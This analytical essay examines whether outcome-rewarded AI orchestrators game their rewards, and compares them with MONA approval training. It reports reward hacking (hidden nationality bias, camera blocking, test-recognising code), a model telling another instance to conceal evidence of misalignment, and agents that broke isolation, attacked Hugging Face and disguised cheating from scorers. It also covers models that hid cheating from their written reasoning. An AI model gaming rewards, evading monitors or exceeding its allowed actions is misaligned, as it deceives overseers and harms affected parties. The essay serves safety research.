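The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its summary. It scored well above 0.4, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score. It gave up only the reward that came from discriminating, the behaviour the designers wanted to prevent.

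An orchestrator could do something similar by phrasing a request so that the subagent guesses the preferred answer. A filter for forbidden words wouldn't detect this.

In the loan experiment, nothing rewarded the first step for writing a useful summary. Lindner thought MONA did well anyway because the applications were short enough for the model to repeat everything relevant, so the experiment barely tested whether approval can teach a model to prepare for later steps. He also suspected that stronger training might let the second step pick up accidental traces of nationality in the summary.

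The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw one go in. But the agent earned a point for every box, so it could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Ignoring a small penalty per move, this hack earned 2 points instead of 1. The designers' scale subtracted a point for the second box, so they valued the hack at 0. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned the hack, while the MONA agent pushed in one box.

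The approval in this case came from a policy that already did the task properly, which no overseer of a hard task would have. The researchers therefore added random errors to the approval. With noisier approval, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do the task at all, but some planning horizons were still long enough to succeed and too short to find the hack. The noise did less harm than Lindner expected. However, random errors are a mild test because they tend to cancel out. Training can exploit a consistent error, such as an overseer always overrating confident reports.

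In another test, the researchers applied MONA training to an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so. This suggests that MONA can remove a hack an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from finding one.

### What the experiments leave open

All three environments had faulty rewards, so they show how MONA helps in that case but not how much performance it loses when the reward is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues expect some loss, since MONA will miss good strategies that its overseer can't recognise, and AlphaGo's famous move might have been one of them. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because they thought developers could still detect and patch those systems' reward hacks.

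Filan suggested measuring how much performance is lost by training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected the program to miss some exceptional moves. He thought it might still become significantly superhuman, because people can recognise a good move, or a good research proposal, that they wouldn't have thought of.

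MONA doesn't address single-step hacks, and these appeared in the coding task, where the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and printed the expected output. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. Lindner argued that a model has less room to deceive in one step than in ten, so these hacks should be easier to find and fix. That depends on the size of the step. He suggested making it as large as possible without letting the model, in a single step, do catastrophic harm or set up a plan nobody can undo.

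There is also no guarantee against longer hacks. A model may have learned one elsewhere, or an action that looks good now may happen to set one up. Planning further ahead doesn't always bring more reward, either. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path, and ends up with −91.

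Approval can also depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried approving each loan summary according to how well a frozen model decided the case after reading it. Training still gave the summary no credit for the learning model's own later decision, but the hack came back. The model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to it. Freezing the subagents therefore doesn't make it safe to rate an orchestrator's request by running it and scoring the result. E3-Orch's performance score is a form of this, since it rates a plan by the final answers that came after it.

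Filan described a subtler version of the problem, in which the overseer correctly predicts a high score without foreseeing the hack that will produce it. An overseer who foresees neither won't favour the steps that lead to the hack, and one who foresees both will reject them. Lindner thought a person thinking a plan through was unlikely to foresee only the score, but agreed that a prediction market could.

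Delegation may make this case more common than he expected. Filan's example was an agent that hands a goal to another optimiser, such as a program, a company or another person. The overseer can tell that the optimiser will probably meet its specification, but not how. Lindner replied that approving the hand-off on that basis brings the outcome reward into the approval, and that the team had no general way to avoid this. Every request to a capable subagent raises the same difficulty to some extent.

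### Rating one request in the iron tree

Suppose the orchestrator has found thirty trials of iron tablets and now writes a request to a subagent: "For trial 12, report how participants were assigned, how many dropped out and why, and quote the passages." In MONA's terms, the situation *s* is the question and everything the orchestrator has read so far, and the action *a* is the request. The immediate reward is zero, because nothing has happened yet. The overseer reads the request before the subagent runs and rates it 0.9, so

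*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*) = 0 + 0.9 = 0.9.

Training uses only that number to adjust the request. The subagent then reports that 40% of participants dropped out, and the orchestrator eventually recommends a blood test. Neither event changes the credit for the request, even if the recommendation turns out to be wrong. If developers also train the subagent, its report gets its own rating.

How safe this is depends on where the 0.9 comes from. Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible sources roughly from safest to least safe. Applied to this request, the ranking looks like this:

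| How the overseer arrives at the rating | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the report would help the overseer finish the review personally | Rejects good requests that the overseer wouldn't know how to use |
| Predicts how useful the report will be to the orchestrator | Overrates a request that is merely well worded |
| Asks a research team or a prediction market | They may foresee that a biased request leads to a high score, and rate it highly without explaining why |
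| Runs the request, finishes the review personally and scores the result | The report may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the orchestrator finish the review in a simulation and scores the result | Brings back most of the incentives of outcome reward |
| Lets the orchestrator finish the real review and scores the result | Is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second source, predicting an action's usefulness, to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.

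MONA is more permissive than Christiano's rule at the last step. In the loan task, the final decision was still rewarded for matching the correct label. Likewise, MONA would let the orchestrator's last step, writing the recommendation, be rewarded for agreeing with an expert review. The orchestrator could then ignore all thirty reports and write whatever the review probably says. MONA wouldn't prevent this hack because it happens within one step, so the overseer would also have to rate whether the recommendation follows from the reports.

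These experiments don't show how well this would work in a large swarm. The language-model tasks had two steps, and Lindner said the team had hoped for very realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them.

### What the ratings would cost

When Filan suggested that MONA might be cheaper to train because it doesn't pass rewards back through many steps, Lindner replied that producing the approval is itself expensive. A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much work it could take for the iron tree. If each attempt at a question includes thirty requests and a person needs two minutes to rate each request, rating one attempt takes an hour. Eight attempts at each of 10,000 training questions would require 2.4 million ratings, three times as many labels as Lightman and colleagues used. Producing them would take 80,000 hours, or about 44 years of full-time work for one person. Outcome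 reward would need 10,000 correct answers and a program to check the model's answers against them.

At $30 an hour, the ratings would cost $2.4 million, which a large AI company could afford. But two minutes is probably too short for difficult work. A doctor who has to read the trial before judging the request might need half an hour and charge $150 an hour, which would raise the total to $180 million.

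To save effort, overseers could give one rating to all thirty requests if they differ only in the name of the trial, which would cut the total to 80,000. But they would miss a request whose wording differs in a way that matters, unless a program compares the requests first. Programs can also take over purely formal checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* derives such checks from the type of output each step is supposed to produce, so a program could check whether a report includes a dropout figure, but not whether anyone needed it.

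After people rate a sample of requests, a learned rater could rate most of the rest. Lightman and colleagues found that labels were about 2.6 times as informative when they focused on wrong solutions that the current judge scored highly. For an orchestrator, that would mean having people rate the requests that the learned rater scores highest. They would have to keep doing this throughout training, because the orchestrator will keep finding new requests that the rater overrates. Copies of the model could help them, as in amplification, but each rating would then require extra model calls.

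Approval saves some computation because the overseer rates a request before anyone acts on it. Suppose the orchestrator drafts eight versions of a request and a subagent needs twenty steps to carry one out. Comparing the drafts by their results takes 160 steps, plus whatever it takes to finish the review eight times. With approval, the subagent carries out only the highest-rated draft, in twenty steps, but a person must spend sixteen minutes rating all eight, at two minutes each.

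## Does the original warning apply to outcome-trained orchestrators?

Rating every request in a delegation tree could cost millions of dollars. Developers have little reason to pay that unless outcome reward would otherwise cause the harm that Christiano and Ought predicted. Their prediction predates orchestrators like Kimi K2.5 and applies to them only if five conditions hold.

| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
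|---|---|---|
| The system can earn the reward without doing the task | Met | Developers and testers have seen it happen |
| Training is strong enough to find the gap | Partly met | It finds large gaps, but small ones are much harder to learn |
| Credit for the result crosses delegation steps | Met | The final score reaches every request the orchestrator wrote |
| The orchestrator comes to write subtasks for their effect on the score | Partly met | K2.5 did this in a crude way, but there is little evidence about the wording of requests |
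| No better-informed overseer judges how the orchestrator splits the task | Met in published systems, unknown elsewhere | Most judges see only finished work, and the large American laboratories have disclosed little |

The warning needs all five. If credit stopped at each request, for instance, a later success couldn't reinforce a bad one.

### Subagents created for a bonus

The most direct evidence is the spurious parallelism in K2.5's training, where the orchestrator learned to collect a bonus by creating subagents that did nothing useful. This evidence is limited, though, because the damage was wasted computation and the gap was in a bonus the designers had added, whereas Christiano worried about gaps in the measure of success itself.

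On one reading, the episode is reassuring. The team noticed the problem and adjusted the reward to fix it. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this kind of care as a normal part of reinforcement learning, since developers have to design tasks that don't lead models to unintended high-scoring solutions. A fault that engineers find and fix during development is a weak argument for abandoning outcome reward.

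But they noticed because the amount of parallel work rose sharply without any meaningful splitting of tasks, when the two should have risen together. A request for "trials that agree with the usual recommendation" would give no such signal, because it raises the measured success rate. Patching therefore removes mostly conspicuous flaws and leaves mostly subtle ones. Suppose a reward has ten conspicuous flaws, each with a 95% chance of being spotted, and ten subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. After patching, 9.5 flaws remain on average, and nine of them are subtle.

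Outsiders can't easily tell how well the patch worked. Zhang's survey of trained orchestration points out that Moonshot AI hasn't published its schedule for phasing out the temporary rewards, or enough detail for anyone to reproduce the training. In *SwarmBench*, Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time through parallel work while running only a moderate number of subagents at once, and K2.5 ran the most. K2.5 may have continued to over-delegate after the temporary rewards ended, but less efficient scheduling would produce the same results.

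Outcome reward is also a poor way to remove such a habit. As Zhang observes, if an orchestrator creates a subagent and succeeds, we can't tell from the record whether it would have succeeded without one.

### What outcome-trained agents do on tests

Tests of AI agents in general provide much stronger evidence that rewards have gaps and that trained models find them. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, by exploiting bugs or using methods that the task ruled out. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

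| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't regard any of the three as robust. Someone who saw only the scores would have credited the model with far more ability than it had shown, and an automatic reward is computed from the scores alone. METR adds that the test's prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

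In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to delegate misconduct by instructing another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, a purpose no overseer would approve. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was overt and that OpenAI caught it. It also warned that if later models misbehave less, they may only have learned to avoid detection, which is the same worry as the one about patching.

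GPT-5.6 Sol isn't unusual. In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, where a model may attack only certain targets in certain ways. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, so AISI concluded that the details of training, including training meant to make a model behave well, matter a great deal. In November 2025, an Anthropic study found that learning to reward hack in training could lead models to misbehave in other ways.

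The clearest case of agents working on the score instead of the task came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets couldn't be attacked in the intended way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, writes that this was the most common motive in the agents' own reasoning, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

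The agents also built a delegation tree that nobody had designed. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Most of its assignments were about making cheating look legitimate to the scorer.

None of this evidence isolates orchestration training as the cause. METR and AISI tested finished models that had been through many kinds of training. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour. One researcher did note that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took on each other's assignments. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis and expect that they missed some of its errors. An orchestrator trained with outcome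 reward might cheat no more than a single agent trained the same way, or it might cheat more because it has more steps to cheat in.

### How small a gap can training find?

A gap in the reward does harm only if its effect is detectable through the noise in training. Suppose an honest request gets a passing answer 70% of the time and a biased one 80%. An experimenter would need about 290 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the bias raised the pass rate only to 71%, the experimenter would need about 33,000 attempts with each.

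Reinforcement learning has much the same problem. The push towards the higher-scoring request grows in proportion to the number of attempts, while the noise grows with the square root of that number, so an advantage one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many attempts to stand out from the noise. Long attempts make this worse because one score covers more decisions. K2.5's attempts can reach 1,500 coordinated steps, and Zhang warns that the signal for any single decision may become very weak at that length, though his argument is qualitative and doesn't prove a rate.

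This gives some protection against subtle gaming, but developers can't rely on it. The same noise stops an orchestrator from learning to write slightly better honest requests, so developers are working to reduce it. E3-Orch, for example, compares several continuations from the same point in an attempt. Any method that helps an orchestrator learn which requests raise the score also helps it learn which biased requests do.

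### A worker that stopped working

The published systems do assign credit across delegation steps, but the effect on the subtasks is less clear. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a setup similar to a small delegation tree. A planner splits a mathematics problem and sets intermediate goals, and a worker does the calculations. One model plays both roles under different instructions. ReMA, the existing training method the paper examines, gives both roles the score for the final answer and applies it to every turn.

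They measured how much a turn mattered by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how far the predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both roles substantially influenced the predictions. After training, the worker's influence had fallen sharply. It often returned a blank, or summarised or copied the planner's text, and the planner did nearly all the reasoning. The worker kept its label but no longer did the work the label described. Ought had expected this of parts trained together on a final score.

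Training didn't improve accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. The score was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, a difference of three problems. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised it to 75.6%, and the training method that Zhang and colleagues designed as a remedy raised it to 78.4%.

Part of the cause was a fault in the training formula. The formula divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the attempt:

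*gₜ* = *Zₜ* / *T*,

where *Zₜ* is the update that turn *t* would otherwise receive and *T* is the number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a five-turn attempt both succeed and have the same *Zₜ*, each turn in the shorter one gets 2.5 times as strong a push. Attempts with a lazy worker tended to be shorter early in training, so this favoured laziness. Zhang and colleagues also claim that the formula penalises short failures less, but dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty larger. The bias therefore favours short attempts only when they succeed, which makes it a less complete explanation than they suggest.

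Zhang and colleagues removed the division, which reduced the laziness but didn't end it. The result partly supports both sides, because an ordinary bug that could be found and fixed caused some of the laziness, but not all of it. Their further remedy rewards turns that influence later ones. It can therefore reward a misleading report, which can be very influential.

In this experiment, the planner took over the worker's job instead of learning to write biased requests. K2.5's pointless subagents are the closest example of subtasks written for the score, but they show only that an orchestrator may delegate for the wrong reason. We don't yet know whether an outcome-trained orchestrator would word a useful-looking request to get a convenient answer.

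### Who could judge the split?

Neither K2.5's graders nor LEAD-RL's judge rates the orchestrator's requests. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (October 2026) comes closer to doing so. Its orchestrator gives each subagent a goal, selected background, a set of tools and a budget. The orchestrator is then trained on the subagents' feedback, as process supervision, and on a reward for the final result.

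This gives the orchestrator information about individual delegations, but the information doesn't come from a better-informed overseer. A subagent asked about trial 12 can report that the paper doesn't include a dropout figure, but it can't know that the orchestrator left out trial 13 because the results were inconvenient. The feedback also arrives only after the subagent has finished, often dozens of steps later, so it depends on outcomes in a way that MONA's safer forms of approval don't.

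Adding a judge wouldn't necessarily satisfy Christiano either. Zhang lists a failure in which the judge belongs to the same model family as the system in training, and the two drift together until the judge's ratings carry no information. Amplification has to guard against the same problem because it uses copies of the model to help the overseer. It does so by having a person direct the copies and give them more time than the model had, but this helps only if the copies don't make the same mistakes.

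### A head start from human text

The model in the 2018 experiments began by answering at random, whereas K2.5's orchestrator had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and roughly as many tokens of mixed text and images. It had seen many examples of people splitting up work before it earned any reward, so a defender of outcome training can argue that imitation still came first. The school mathematics results support this argument, because a model that imitated people and then trained on answers made few faulty steps.

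How long the head start lasts depends on what holds the model to it. Some versions of the training algorithm subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of weight β, the ideal result of training gives each plan a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(score / β).

For the iron question, the grader passes the dishonest plan, G, 80% of the time and the honest plan 70% of the time. Suppose the starting model picks G 5% of the time, as people do. With a strong penalty (β = 0.1), training raises that to about 12.5%. With a weak one (β = 0.01), training raises it to 99.9%. The strong penalty preserves the starting habits, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

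The head start also matters most on familiar work. Sullivan and Koller (2026) found in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that outcome reward moved models away from ordinary language when the task needed behaviour that training couldn't draw out of the starting model. Moonshot AI chose tasks for Agent Swarm that a single agent would struggle to finish, so some of what the orchestrator learned may have been behaviour of this kind. But Sullivan and Koller studied written reasoning, not delegation, and the model they trained to illustrate the drift has only a billion parameters, though they also show odd language from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models. The tests of finished models are more telling, because GPT-5.6 Sol and the models that AISI examined had also learned from human text and still cheated.

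### Readable requests

An orchestrator delegates in words, so an overseer can read its requests and a monitor can search them. This is probably the best reason to expect less trouble than Christiano did, provided the requests stay readable and reveal their purpose.

Outcome reward doesn't require either. Sullivan and Koller define a model's language drift as

LD = E[ KL( human text ‖ model text ) ],

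the average over prompts of a standard measure of how far the model's text is from what people would write. They prove that outcome reward sets no upper limit on this drift, while supervised training on fixed examples does. The reason is simple. Outcome reward depends on the answer, so any wording that leads to the same answer earns the same amount. Suppose people choose equally between two wordings, and the model uses one of them only once in a million times. The drift is then about 6.2. If the model uses it once in a trillion times, the drift is about 13.1, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero.

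Both wordings in the example could be perfectly clear, so a huge drift by this measure doesn't have to mean unreadable text, which makes the proof less alarming. Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. But their measure includes the answer as well as the reasoning, and by that measure a model that is always right differs without limit from people who sometimes make mistakes. They acknowledge that the change can be entirely in the answers, but argue that if a model gave correct answers after reasoning that people would consider wrong, its words would have changed meaning.

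Experiments with messages between agents show more directly that success doesn't depend on people being able to read them. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026), two agents used a compressed style called BabelTele that is harder for people to read. Two copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro used 39% fewer tokens and kept 96.6% of their original score, while Gemini paired with GPT-5.4 used 44% fewer and kept 99.7%. The result shows that an orchestrator trained to save tokens would lose little performance by becoming harder to read, but not that outcome reward would produce this style, because the agents were instructed to use it.

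Readable messages can still be hard to oversee. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used words, but Wijk and colleagues found their messages difficult to interpret without a lot of context, and there were more than 70,000 messages and files. Messages may also leave out their purpose. AISI found that models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning, and that when asked afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A request for "trials that agree with the usual recommendation" is easy to catch because its purpose is obvious. "Start with the trials that the main guidelines cite" looks like sensible research but might have the same effect.

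### Limits on the episode and on the subagents

In K2.5's swarm training, each episode ends when the orchestrator answers or runs out of steps, and nothing it does in one episode earns credit in the next. This should remove much of the incentive for the long-range schemes that worried Christiano, such as building another AI to secure future rewards. The incentive to make a biased request remains, because that request is rewarded within the same episode.

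The boundary also holds only if episodes can't affect each other. OpenAI has described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. In July, some of the agents trying to fool the test's scorer ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. A score that covered only an agent's own task wouldn't directly teach it to sacrifice that task. So limiting what agents get credit for evidently doesn't guarantee that their behaviour stays within the same limits. The sacrifices also don't fit well with a simple version of the warning, in which each agent does whatever raises its own score. OpenAI's training in collaboration may explain them.

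Freezing the subagents protects better, because a frozen subagent can't learn to return blanks. But it can still respond to a leading question, as the frozen model in the MONA loan experiment responded to the tone of a summary. Zhang calls freezing the safest option for credit assignment and the most common in practice, but lists several systems that train both roles. Developers will have more reason to train both as frozen subagents begin to limit the orchestrator's performance.

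### Where the answers can be checked

Many of the tasks used for outcome training have answers that a program can check without error. The warning is much weaker for these tasks than for something like business advice. If a program verifies every line of a mathematical proof, the proof is correct however the orchestrator divided the work, and nobody has to trust the intermediate messages.

Most exact checks cover less than that. In AISI's hacking tests, a model has to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers, and a program can easily check whether the sequence is right. The program can't detect whether the model found it by solving the exercise or by attacking something out of bounds. Within hours, the agents in the Hugging Face case had a general way to produce correct sequences, and they spent the following days trying to make this look legitimate. Their correct sequences proved nothing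 about the skill the test was meant to measure.

An orchestrator that reviews trials of iron tablets is in an even weaker position. A program can check whether a cited trial exists, and perhaps whether the numbers match, but not whether the orchestrator chose the trials fairly. K2.5's training relies on learned graders for open-ended work like this. The defence is therefore strong for tasks where passing the check amounts to doing the job, but it weakens as developers extend outcome training to work whose value no program can test.

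### Training one orchestrator in different ways

Researchers could settle much of this by training the same orchestrator with different signals and comparing the requests it writes. The versions would share a starting model, frozen subagents and tasks, and would differ only in what earns credit:

| Version | Signal | What gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An overseer rates each request before a subagent sees it | That request only |
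| Summed approval | The same ratings, added up | Every request that came before them |
| Outcome | A grader scores the final answer | Every request in the attempt |

The version with summed approval would help show whether any difference comes from who judges the work or from how far back rewards are credited to earlier steps. The grader would have a known flaw, such as a preference for answers that agree with existing guidelines. The researchers would also measure performance with a more accurate score that isn't used in training, as the MONA team did with its better tests.

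They could then isolate the effect of the requests by giving each version's requests to fresh subagents and having one separate model write all the final answers. If the outcome-trained requests do better with the flawed grader and worse on the accurate score, the warning applies. If they do better on both, the defenders of outcome training are right, at least for tasks of that kind. If the approval-trained requests do worse on both, the ratings cost money and made the orchestrator less capable without making it more honest. Wu and colleagues came fairly close to this test when they compared subagents' reports under different rewards, but they didn't compare the orchestrator's requests.

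People could also judge whether each request is leading without knowing which version wrote it. If the requests were independent, they would have to read about 430 from each version to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share that are leading. But requests from a single training run aren't independent, and Sullivan and Koller found that separate runs from the same model and data developed different language, so each version would need several runs.

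A small addition would test the two readings of spurious parallelism. One group could plant a dozen flaws in the reward, some obvious and some subtle. A second group could then train the orchestrator and patch any flaws the group noticed. Finally, the first group would count how many flaws the orchestrator still exploited.
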